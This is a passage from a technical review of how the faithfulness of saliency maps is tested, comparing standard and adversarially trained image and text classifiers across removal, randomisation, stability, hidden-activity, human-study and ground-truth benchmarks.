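They also introduced RelEx, which optimises a map on noisy copies of the image and penalises the map's total size. The table shows relevance scores for a standard and a robust ResNet-50 under the weakest attack in their comparison.

| Method | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.07 | 0.35 |
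| SmoothGrad | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| RelEx | 0.94 | 0.78 |

If masks had no effect on the robust model, its confidence would have been the same value $q$ whether the marked region was removed or kept. $P$ and $D$ would both equal $q$, and $R$ would be $2q(1-q)$, which can't exceed 0.5. Grad-CAM and RelEx both scored above 0.5, so their masks must have changed the robust model's confidence.

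The table is much weaker evidence that robust models have more faithful maps. Lim and colleagues used images they had already attacked, which probably damaged the standard model's prediction before any masking began. The two models were also trained on different datasets, the robust one on a subset of ImageNet. Which model scores better also depends on the saliency method. RelEx, which optimises its maps to preserve the prediction, did better on the standard model, possibly because a carefully chosen mask, like an attack, can change a standard model's output more easily.

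### Masking words in text classifiers

*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) provides a larger test of how models react to removal by comparing text classifiers built on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The "robustly optimised" in RoBERTa's full name refers to an improved training recipe, not to adversarial training. For each text, the researchers ranked the words with Integrated Gradients and replaced them one by one with a marker for an unknown word until the predicted class changed. If this took $C$ of the $N$ words, the text scores $1 - C/N$, and fidelity is the average score over texts. A text whose prediction never changes scores zero, however good the map is.

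For example, the classifier was 99% confident that "The beautiful images and solemn words", a phrase from a film review, was positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" reduced its confidence to 72%, but masking more words raised it again, to 95% when only "words" was left. The map had apparently found the important words, but the phrase received the worst possible score.

The effect was largest for two classifiers that detected toxic comments on Wikipedia. They performed about equally well (F1 scores of 90.3 for BERT and 90.7 for RoBERTa), but fidelity was 30.4% for BERT and 11.8% for RoBERTa. On 86% of the comments, RoBERTa's prediction never changed, compared with 9% for BERT. An earlier study by Yoo and Qi found a similar gap between the two architectures and suggested that RoBERTa may be less interpretable.

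The makeup of the validation set suggests a different explanation. About 91% of its comments were not toxic, and deleting words from a harmless comment should almost never make it toxic. Yet BERT changed its prediction on 91% of comments. If the tested comments had the same mix, BERT must have relabelled most of the harmless ones as toxic once enough words were missing. RoBERTa did not, which seems more sensible, but this lowered its fidelity score.

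The results on comments where the prediction changed support this reading. RoBERTa's prediction changed on 14% of comments. Since the others score zero, its average on those 14% must be about 84%, meaning that masking roughly one word in six was enough to change the prediction. BERT's average on the comments where its prediction changed was only 33%, so the change typically required masking two thirds of the words. By this measure, RoBERTa's maps did much better on the comments where the test could evaluate them. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because the two sets of comments differ.

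Crothers and colleagues also measured how masking changed the models' internal representations. Masking half the words shifted the average representation of the Wikipedia comments by 0.40 in BERT and 0.15 in RoBERTa, on a measure based on cosine similarity. The smaller shift may explain why RoBERTa's predictions were more stable. However, masking moved the texts away from the original data in both models, so neither model's response to masked text reliably shows how it treats ordinary text.

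Masking words until the prediction changes is itself a simple adversarial attack, as long as the correct label stays the same. In one news item about a vote in Venezuela, an attack that replaced "vote" with "election" changed the predicted topic from world news to business. Masking "vote" had the same effect. A model that resisted both changes would be better, but its stability would lower its score on the masking test. Fidelity was also generally higher on texts that had already been altered to fool the model. For BERT on film reviews, it was 87.9% under one attack, compared with 49.1% without it. Predictions on altered texts often depend on a few changed words, and masking those words restores the original prediction.

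### Adversarial training and fidelity

If resistance to attack always lowered fidelity, adversarially trained classifiers should have lower scores. Crothers and colleagues trained 32 of them, one for each combination of four datasets, two architectures and four attacks. Half of each training set consisted of original texts and half of altered ones. The table gives fidelity on unaltered texts, in per cent, with the range over the four attacks:

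| Dataset | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 49.1 | 45.4–49.9 | 45.5 | 42.0–49.2 |
| Wikipedia comments | 30.4 | 41.2–64.3 | 11.8 | 28.0–61.3 |
| Civil Comments | 10.3 | 32.1–80.5 | 5.0 | 60.3–86.9 |
| Climate tweets | 67.8 | 65.8–69.4 | 72.2 | 68.8–72.4 |

They correctly conclude that adversarial training had no consistent effect across datasets, but the results do follow a pattern. Fidelity moved by less than four points in either direction on film reviews and climate tweets, but rose by between 11 and 82 points for all 16 models on the two datasets of toxic comments. Before adversarial training, RoBERTa never changed its prediction on 94% of the Civil Comments texts. After training against one attack, its fidelity was 86.9%, so that share must have fallen to about 13% or less.

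So adversarial training had made this model far more sensitive to masking. Perhaps the altered texts were mostly disguised toxic comments, and the model learned to associate strange words with toxicity. It might then have associated the marker for an unknown word with toxicity too. Crothers and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would explain why the rise occurred on only those two datasets.

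These results refute the general claim that adversarial training makes a model ignore missing input, but they aren't enough to predict what will happen with images. The text classifiers learned from a fixed collection of successful attacks, whereas adversarial training on images usually computes a new attack against the current model at every step. Word replacement also has no close equivalent to a limit on how much each pixel value may change.

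### The case for comparing maps only within one model

Crothers and colleagues conclude that masking tests are meaningful for comparing explanations of one model but not for comparing models, because partly masked texts are unlike the training data and each model reacts to them differently. They cite earlier work by Zafar and colleagues in which two models with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights, got very different scores. The difference in scores between a standard and a robust model might therefore be no larger than the difference between two standard models, and a fair comparison would at least need several training runs of each.

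How a model should respond to masking also depends on the task. Removing the only positive word from a film review should probably change the prediction, while removing words from a polite comment should not make it toxic. The researchers add that relying on very few words isn't necessarily good, even though it raises fidelity. An earlier version of the paper, *Faithful to Whom?* (2023), calls it "not theoretically sound" to judge interpretability with a measure that penalises robustness without considering the dataset. The later version says only that considering the dataset is important.

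The milder wording fits the evidence better. The experiments show that uncorrected scores can be badly misleading, but Crothers and colleagues didn't try corrections such as a random baseline for each model or the best and worst possible orders. Comparing maps within one model doesn't guarantee a good test either. RoBERTa's maps scored zero on 86% of the Wikipedia comments, so a comparison of attribution methods on that model could depend largely on the few comments whose predictions change.

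Testers could avoid heavily masked inputs by changing one feature at a time and correlating the changes in the model's confidence with the map's scores. Crothers and colleagues warn that such a test resembles an attribution method, so it may only compare one explanation with another. The same concern applies to tests that restore adversarially perturbed pixels, because the gradient produces both the attack and the maps that score best.

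## Checks that do not remove pixels: randomised weights, stability, internal activity and human judgement

Removal tests and small-perturbation tests score a saliency map by the model's output on altered images, so the model's confidence and robustness affect the result. A tester can also alter the network instead of the image and see whether the map changes.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed a map for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random values, and computed the map again. A map that stays the same can't be explaining anything the network learned. An edge detector is the extreme case, since it draws the same outlines whatever the network. Some popular attribution methods produced maps very similar to an edge detector's.

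The researchers randomised the layers' weights cumulatively, starting with the layer nearest the output, and also one layer at a time. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps are attractively crisp, but they hardly changed even when every weight was random.

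With Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomised. The absolute scores kept a high rank correlation with those from the original model, but the correlation for signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Whether these methods pass therefore depends on whether the tester keeps the signs. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map regardless of the weights. For example, if a digit has a black background coded as zero, every background pixel scores zero for any network.

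A second version of the test randomises the training labels instead. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but it did no better than chance on new images. Integrated Gradients maps for such a network still showed the shape of the digit, and the researchers warned that an analyst could mistake the map for a legitimate explanation.

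Passing these checks shows very little, although failing them is informative. Sarpong and Commey call them necessary but not sufficient. A method that drew new random noise for each network would pass easily, because its maps would never match. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes two existing methods pass by letting the class logits compete for each pixel, but claims only that this possibly improves the maps.

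The size of the change is even less informative than the verdict. Many testers measure it with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps and near 0 for unrelated ones. For each patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, the index multiplies a factor that compares their average scores by a factor that compares their patterns. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the second factor is

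$$\frac{2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)}{\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B)}$$

Suppose a method always produces the same edges, with variance 1, and adds independent noise with variance 3 for each network. The covariance is 1 and each variance is 4, so the second factor is about 2/8, or 0.25. Without the noise it would be 1. The noise makes the method look far more sensitive to the weights, although it still doesn't use them.

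Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. It helps to explain their conflicting results on ImageNet, where guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients under randomisation but much better in a test that replaced highly ranked patches with blurred ones. They acknowledge that the blurring test has the usual problems of removal tests. Still, one can't rank methods by how much a map changes under randomisation if noise increases that change.

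Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so the lake should stay blank in the map. Strongly active features also tend to remain influential. If one group of hidden units is at least three times as active as another of the same size, and random weights give the more active group a positive total effect, then by their theorem the less active group will match that effect at most about 10% of the time. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation affects a map at all.

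Even that verdict can depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so maps from trained and untrained networks may both highlight it. They removed the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the missing half. Guided backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. The method can therefore be sensitive to the weights, but users still can't learn much about what training changed from its maps of the standard ImageNet networks that Adebayo and colleagues tested.

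Judging whether a map has changed enough after randomisation is less arbitrary with a reference level for similarity. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth system, randomised all the weights with five different seeds. The trained model's Integrated Gradients maps were less similar to the random models' maps than the random models' maps were to one another. Structure copied from the input should raise both similarities, so it can't explain the difference. A failed test also needs diagnosis. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method barely responded to random weights in the last three layers. The paper traced this to exploding gradients, a numerical fault that swamped the effect of those layers.

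Robustness probably has little effect on a clear pass or failure, but it could affect the similarity score. A standard model's gradient map is noisy, which lowers SSIM. If adversarial training removes the noise, and the lower layers preserve some of the map's structure after the upper layers are randomised, the same method could appear less sensitive to the weights when applied to the robust model. This follows from Binder and colleagues' argument, but no study seems to have tested it on adversarially trained models.

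### Stability under small changes

Stability tests alter the image slightly and measure how much the map changes, rather than how much the output changes. To test input-side stability, Bhusal and colleagues add Gaussian noise to an image, check that the predicted class stays the same, and compute the SSIM between the maps for the original and noisy images. A higher SSIM counts as more stable.

An edge detector would do well on this test too, since a little noise hardly moves an outline. An unstable map, on the other hand, may be an accurate description of an unstable model. Bhusal and colleagues show this, perhaps unintentionally, with a bound for a model of one layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$. If $\phi$ is the plain gradient map, then for a nearby image $x'$,

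$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \le \sup_z |H''(z)| \; \|w\|^2 \; \|x' - x\|$$

The right-hand side contains the curvature of $H$, the size of the weights and the size of the alteration. The first two are properties of the model, and the gradient is exact whatever their values. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient map is perfectly stable. A tester who compared it with a sharply curved model might credit the attribution method for stability that comes from the linear model's smoothness.

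Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object to input-side measures for a similar reason. Those measures assume that the model behaves the same way on both inputs, but if its behaviour changes, a faithful map *should* change. They propose dividing the relative change in the map by the change in the input, in the hidden representation or in the logits. The last of these is relative output stability (ROS):

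$$\text{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|S(x) - S(x')\|,\; \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The division inside the norm in the numerator is pixel by pixel, and $S$ is the vector of logits. The maximum is over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and the constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Despite the name, lower values mean more stable maps.

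ROS accounts for the model's behaviour but also depends on the scale of its logits. Halving every logit leaves the predictions unchanged but doubles ROS, because the denominator halves while the relative change in the gradient map stays the same, since the map halves everywhere. Relative changes also give great weight to tiny scores, so a pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one that goes from 1 to 2. Both properties could put robust models at a disadvantage, since adversarial training makes the output change less and the gradient map sparser.

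Smoothing can also make a saliency map more stable but less faithful to the model. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) study stability to randomness in training, which is different from stability to input noise. They trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and compared the maps for the same test image. SmoothGrad made the two networks' maps more alike. As the noise level rises, their bound on instability shrinks towards zero, but their upper bound on the distance between the smoothed map and the original gradient grows in proportion. They suggest that someone studying a general phenomenon may prefer the stable map, while someone debugging one model's mistake needs the map that stays closer to that model.

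Another definition requires only that a map stay the same when *unimportant* features change. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) includes it in a survey of the field. The definition is sensible in principle, but to apply it, one must already know which features are unimportant, which is what people use the map to find out.

### Separating the method from the model

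Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to make a method's stability score independent of how robust the model is. They compare an image $x$ only with nearby images $\tilde{x}$ for which the logit of the predicted class changes by at most $\delta$. Their score, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the maps:

$$\text{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\|\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x})\|_2\big], \qquad |S_c(x) - S_c(\tilde{x})| \le \delta, \quad \|x - \tilde{x}\|_2 \le \rho$$

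Lower values are better. Random noise doesn't reliably produce such images. In one example, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half the copies. The researchers therefore train a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second can't distinguish from real ones. They train a separate generator for each image on about 1,500 copies of it and add terms to the loss for the logit and the predicted class.

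OSR was tested on pairs of networks, one well trained and one stopped after an epoch or two. On CIFAR-10, the two networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. An older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last among the attribution methods on the well-trained network and fourth on the other. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both networks, and did so on handwritten digits and chest X-rays as well.

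This is encouraging for comparing methods, but OSR scores aren't comparable between models. OSR uses the raw distance between maps, so dividing all of a model's logits by ten makes its gradient maps appear ten times as stable on the same images. The limit on the logit is also loose. The examples use a $\delta$ of 5, and changing one logit by 5 can change the odds between two classes by a factor of about 150. A robust model with small logits might satisfy that limit on almost any nearby image. Kiourti and colleagues didn't test adversarially trained models.

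A model can also give equal outputs for different reasons. For example, a model that outputs the larger of two numbers gives 1 for both (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), but the correct gradient map changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). OSR would penalise the method for this change, although both maps are exact.

*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) combines two measures so that a useless map is less likely to score well. Consistency is the average SSIM between maps when a flip, rotation or change in contrast leaves the prediction the same, after undoing any flip or rotation in the map. Sensitivity is the average of one minus the SSIM when the prediction changes because the image changed or the tester used an earlier training checkpoint. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two. An edge detector with a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.1 would score only 0.18, and random noise would score low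 because its maps are inconsistent.

Every attribution method they tested scored higher on average on transformers than on convolutional networks, and they conclude that transformers have better explanations. The score can't establish this, because the model's own predictions determine which pairs of maps count towards consistency and which towards sensitivity, so the test generally differs between models. The transformers' maps might also have been less noisy. A comparison between standard and robust models would have the same problems.

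### Adversarial training with smoothed features

Bhusal and colleagues used several of these measures to study how adversarial training affects saliency maps. They trained three models on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNette and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey images of clothing. The first model had standard training, the second had adversarial training, and the third had adversarial training plus a smoothing block near the input. This block blurs each feature map with a Gaussian filter, recombines the blurred maps with learned weights and adds the result to the original features. On CIFAR-10, smoothing hardly affected accuracy, which was 80.8% on unaltered images and 53.9% under attack.

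They measured sparsity with the Gini index. If $\phi_{(1)}, \dots, \phi_{(d)}$ are the absolute scores of the $d$ pixels from smallest to largest, the index is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\phi_{(k)}}{\|\phi\|_1} \cdot \frac{d - k + 0.5}{d}$$

Equal scores give 0, and a single non-zero score gives $1 - 1/d$, which is nearly 1 for an image.

The table gives results for the standard, adversarially trained and smoothed adversarially trained models, in that order. All scores are averages over 1,000 test images that all three models classified correctly. The last column is the AOPC from ROAD, which fills in removed pixels from their neighbours.

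| Dataset and method | Gini index (higher is sparser) | ROS (lower is better) | ROAD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, plain gradient | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 |
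| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 0.42 / 0.49 / 0.49 |
| ImageNette, plain gradient | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.67 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.38 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser in all six comparisons, most of all for plain gradients on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Sparsity increased only slightly on ImageNette, which isn't surprising because training there used a bound of only 1/255 and left the model barely robust.

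Sparsity isn't evidence of faithfulness. In the earlier example with four patches, the scores (0.40, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08) predicted every change in the model's output exactly, while (0.74, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) exaggerated the first patch's effect. Yet the misleading map is sparser, with a Gini index of 0.69 compared with 0.33 for the accurate map.

Adversarial training improved one measure of stability and worsened another. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images, the adversarially trained models' maps were more stable than the standard models' maps by SSIM on all three datasets, and smoothing made them more stable still. But adversarial training worsened ROS in all six comparisons. They interpret this as a trade-off in which the maps resist input noise but can change noticeably when the logits vary only slightly.

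The scale of the logits could produce the same pattern, because adversarial training is meant to make the logits vary only slightly. If the maps of both CIFAR-10 models changed by the same relative amount, logit changes about 9% smaller in the robust model would be enough to raise ROS from 2.33 to 2.55. The robust model's near-zero scores could also raise ROS. Reporting the numerator and denominator of ROS separately would show whether the maps really became less stable.

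Smoothing improved ROS only slightly in some cases. For plain gradients on CIFAR-10, ROS went from 2.55 to 2.54, and it did not return to the standard model's level in any of the six comparisons in the table. Other filters gave inconsistent results. A median filter improved ROS for plain gradients on Fashion-MNIST to 10.01, better than the standard model, but worsened it for Integrated Gradients to 11.94. The measurements may also be imprecise. The smoothed CIFAR-10 model's ROS for Integrated Gradients is 4.36 in the paper's main results, slightly worse than the standard model's 4.25, but 4.16 in its comparison of filters, which is better than the standard model.

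ROAD is the only measure in the table that is meant to assess faithfulness. Adversarial training raised the score in three comparisons, lowered it slightly in two and left one unchanged. Using images that all the models classify correctly gives them the same starting accuracy, which removes one source of bias. But a model may still lose accuracy faster because it was closer to a wrong answer, or because it is more sensitive to filled-in pixels. The researchers don't report a random baseline for each model, so the rise from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 could come from better maps or a more fragile model.

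Comparing methods within each model is more informative. Integrated Gradients had a higher faithfulness score (ROAD) than the plain gradient on all nine models, but worse output-side stability (ROS) on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Choosing between the two methods by ROS on those datasets would therefore have selected the one with the worse ROAD score.

### Checking hidden activity

ROAD, deletion and insertion measure only the network's output. A partly restored image might produce the original prediction by activating hidden features that did not contribute to that prediction on the intact image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) calls this "pathway rerouting".

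To see whether this happens, they developed Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), which adjusts a series of nested masks to maximise the target class's logit at each stage of insertion. They then used cosine similarity to compare hidden activity on the partly restored images with hidden activity on the intact one. A value of 1 means that the two patterns point in the same direction.

Activity can change without affecting the output, so they also tested which features the prediction depends on. On the intact image, they switched off channels near the end of the network one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowered the confidence most, until the confidence fell below half its original value. They kept these channels off and repeated the insertion test. If $A$ is the original insertion score and $A_{-S}$ the score without the channels, the ratio is

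$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A}$$

A high $\rho$ means that the insertion score survives the loss of features that supported the original prediction, which suggests rerouting. These are the results for VGG16 on ImageNet:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | $\rho$ (lower is better) | Cosine similarity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.477 | 0.358 | 0.640 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.561 |
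| EQO | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.344 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.688 |

EQO had by far the highest insertion score, but most of that score remained after the important channels were switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score, so the low ratios for RISE and Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) aren't just a result of damaging the network. In a further test, EQO's optimisation could make convolutional networks predict a requested class from an all-black image in at least 92.8% of cases.

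ClipGrad blocks any optimisation step that would push a hidden activation further from its value on the intact image. With ClipGrad, EQO lost much of its insertion score but still beat the established methods, while its $\rho$ fell to the same level as theirs. High insertion scores therefore don't always require rerouting. The same checks would be worth running on other maps optimised for insertion, such as those from Ra-NEM.

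Zhang and McMillan look for low similarity together with high insertion and high $\rho$, because low similarity alone does not show rerouting. Integrated Gradients had a cosine similarity of only 0.260, lower than EQO's, but its insertion score was 0.098, which means its partly restored images mostly failed to produce the original prediction by any route.

They say their measures can rank methods but not certify them. Every partly restored image changes the hidden activity somewhat, and no value of $\rho$ marks the point at which an explanation becomes wrong. Switching channels off can itself create unnatural activity. On a vision transformer, where they masked image patches instead of channels, the ratio was 0.453 for EQO but 0.467 and 0.462 for two established methods, so this check did not single out the map that had exploited the metric.

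Their main experiments don't include adversarially trained models, and robustness could affect the two measures differently. If adversarial training makes hidden activity less responsive to altered pixels, similarity would rise for every map, including a random one. The ratio $\rho$ is safer because it cancels any difference in confidence that scales both insertion scores equally. But $\rho$ could still change if a robust model spreads its evidence over more channels or reacts differently to losing them. Before comparing a robust model with a standard one, a tester should therefore compute both measures for random maps on each model.

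### Ratings and performance on a task

Human studies can measure what people think of a map or what they can do with it. Bhusal and colleagues measured opinions by having 65 participants rate maps from all three models, without telling them which model produced which map. Participants rated the maps on trust and on whether they gave enough information to understand the decision. They saw ten images from Fashion-MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10.

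| Rating | Standard | Adversarially trained | Smoothed adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When participants saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed model's map the most comprehensible, 27% chose the adversarially trained model's and 15% chose the standard model's. Several said the adversarially trained model's maps were sharp but incomplete.

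These differences are large and probably real, but they concern plausibility. Participants trusted the standard models' classifications least, even though those models were about ten percentage points more accurate on ordinary images than the adversarially trained ones, on both datasets. Trusting the adversarially trained models more could still be reasonable for someone who cares mainly about resistance to attack, but participants weren't asked about attacks.

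A performance test instead gives people a question with a correct answer. Daroya and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people predicted a network's activations with and without visual explanations. The condition without explanations is the control, which measures how well people do from the images alone, so the tester can attribute any improvement to the explanations. The wolf and husky study by Ribeiro and colleagues came close to this design. More students mentioned the snow after seeing the explanations, but the same students answered both times, and no separate group looked at the predictions a second time without explanations.

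A study could compare a robust model with a standard one by asking people to predict how each will classify an altered photograph. The no-map control matters even more here, because a robust model may be easier to predict without any map. Suppose people are right about the standard model 60% of the time without a map and 70% with one, and right about the robust model 75% and 77% of the time. They predict the robust model better in both conditions, but the standard model's maps help them more. A third group should see maps from the other model. If those helped just as much, people would be learning from a clear picture of the object, and the improvement wouldn't show that the maps describe the model they came from.

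## Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers can also build a dataset or network for which they know the correct saliency map beforehand, then check whether an attribution method finds it. If the construction works, they don't have to guess which features the model relies on. However, many constructions establish the answer to a slightly different question from that one.

### Two kinds of ground truth

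*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the trained model's prediction. A saliency map describes the model, so it can be shown to be faithful only by comparing it with the features that influence the prediction. But a dataset's designer directly controls only the features that determine the label. Many benchmarks therefore assume that an accurate model must use those features.

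*AttributionLab* (2023) gives an example where this assumption fails. Each image in a synthetic dataset had informative objects both in the centre and at the edge, but a network learned to classify every training image correctly from the objects at the edge alone. A faithful map for this network would leave the centre unmarked, and a benchmark based on the dataset's design would count that as a mistake.

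Adversarial training widens the gap between the features that predict the label and the features a model uses, because it leads the model to discard some predictive features. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) measures a feature's usefulness, meaning how informative it is about the label, separately from its robustness, meaning how informative it remains under the worst allowed alteration. In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, the 10,000 weak features are useful as a group but not robust. The standard model uses them, and the robust model uses only the one strong feature. A map that gives the weak features a score of zero is therefore correct about the robust model, but anyone who graded it against the data would wrongly conclude that the attribution method had missed 10,000 relevant features.

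### Planted features and altered labels

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, made accuracy much better evidence of what a model uses. They take photographs of two bird species, keep each label with probability $r$, and flip it otherwise. They then alter part of the image, for instance by adding a watermark, depending on the *new* label. A classifier that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the birds carry no information about the label, and such a classifier has less than a one in $10^{43}$ chance of getting 95% of 200 test images right.

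The correct region has to include places where an alteration is missing. If only positive images have a watermark in the corner, a model can predict "negative" because the corner is empty, and a faithful map would then mark the empty corner. For a region $F$ and scores $s_i$, Zhou and colleagues measure the share of the map that falls inside:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

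They trained 100 networks with $r = 0.5$ and five kinds of alteration: blurring, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise and a watermark. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so nearly all the score should have been inside the altered region. None of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. The best, SHAP, put 69% of its score inside the altered regions, compared with the 40% expected from a random map, since the regions covered 40% of the image on average. The methods usually detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Except for SHAP with watermarks, they did not consistently improve as the alteration became more visible or as the network came to depend on it more during training.

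When $r$ is above 0.5, the model can also use the birds, so the altered region's correct share of the credit is less obvious. Zhou and colleagues derive a minimum from Shapley values. A perfect classifier is 100% accurate when it has the altered region, with or without the rest of the image. Its accuracy is at most $r$ with only the rest, and 50% with neither. The region therefore raises accuracy by 0.5 if it is added first and by at least $1 - r$ if it is added second. The average of these two gains, divided by the total gain of 0.5, is at least $1.5 - r$. At $r = 0.7$, the region should get at least 80% of the credit, but many of the maps gave it less.

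This design suits comparisons of standard and robust models. A robust model might never learn a faint alteration such as pixel noise, but with $r = 0.5$ its accuracy would then stay near 50%, so the tester would know to exclude that model. If both models are accurate, both must use the altered region.

A model might still use the rest of the photograph as well. The rest contains no information about the label by itself, but comparing it with a region helps to tell whether someone has brightened that region. If a model makes this comparison, a faithful map would give the rest of the photograph some score.

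### Inputs that matter without predicting the label

Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Suppose a classifier has to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones in photos taken under lamps of varying colour. The wall behind the tomatoes has nothing to do with ripeness, but it shows the lamp's colour, so a good classifier can use it to correct the tomato's colour.

In numbers, let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $n$ be a disturbance of $+0.25$ or $-0.25$ that is independent of the label. The model sees two inputs:

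$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The linear model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the label $y$ exactly. Its weights are $(1, -1)$, so both inputs affect its output equally, even though $x_2$ is uncorrelated with $y$. A benchmark that takes its ground truth from the data would count any nonzero score for $x_2$ as an error.

Srinivas and colleagues make this mistake in one of their arguments about robust models, where they claim that a linear model with the lowest squared error must give zero weight to any input uncorrelated with the label. In the example, the best model without $x_2$ has an average squared error of about 0.06, while the model that uses it has zero error. The uninformative features in the artificial dataset of Hooker and colleagues were also suppressors, which the fitted model used to cancel noise.

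Adversarial training can make a model stop using a suppressor. An adversary who may change each input by 0.6 can fool the model $x_1 - x_2$ every time, because changing both inputs by 0.5 is enough to bring the output to zero. The same adversary can never fool a model that uses only the sign of $x_1$, because $x_1$ is always at least 0.75 away from zero. The robust model's map gives $x_2$ no score, which matches the data, while the standard model's map does score $x_2$, which the benchmark counts as an error. The benchmark would therefore rate the robust model higher, even though each map describes its own model exactly.

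*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* includes a benchmark with this weakness. Its images show circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and the backgrounds have the same distribution for all six classes. The networks reach about 99% accuracy, and the paper treats any score on the background as a definite error. Networks this accurate surely use the shapes, but they may also use the surroundings to work out where a shape ends.

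The benchmark uses cosine similarity to compare each map with a mask of the whole shape. A map that marks a fraction $q$ of the shape's pixels equally, and nothing else, has a similarity of $\sqrt{q}$. A network that recognises squares by their corners might rely on only 4% of the pixels, so a perfectly faithful map would score 0.2. This could put robust models at a disadvantage, since $\ell_\infty$ training makes gradient maps sparser.

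The paper used the benchmark mainly to grade other metrics by how well they agreed with the masks. Average Drop agreed least, both on this benchmark and on a second synthetic dataset. It also failed against Fake-CAM, so the conclusion probably doesn't depend on the exact masks.

### Image grids and disconnected networks

A tester can get a firmer answer by controlling which parts of the input can reach the output. Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, start from an existing test that arranges pictures of different classes in an $n \times n$ grid. It asks for a map of one class and measures what share of the map's positive scores lands on the right picture. If $T_j$ is the total of the positive scores in picture $j$, the result for picture $i$ is

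$$L_i = \frac{T_i}{\sum_j T_j}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map on a 2 by 2 grid scores 0.25. The test uses only pictures that the model classifies confidently, in the hope that no picture contains evidence for another picture's class. Rao and colleagues show that this can fail in a grid with two dogs of different breeds. The model classified each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid the second dog influenced the logit for the first dog's breed. A map that marks both dogs may therefore be faithful.

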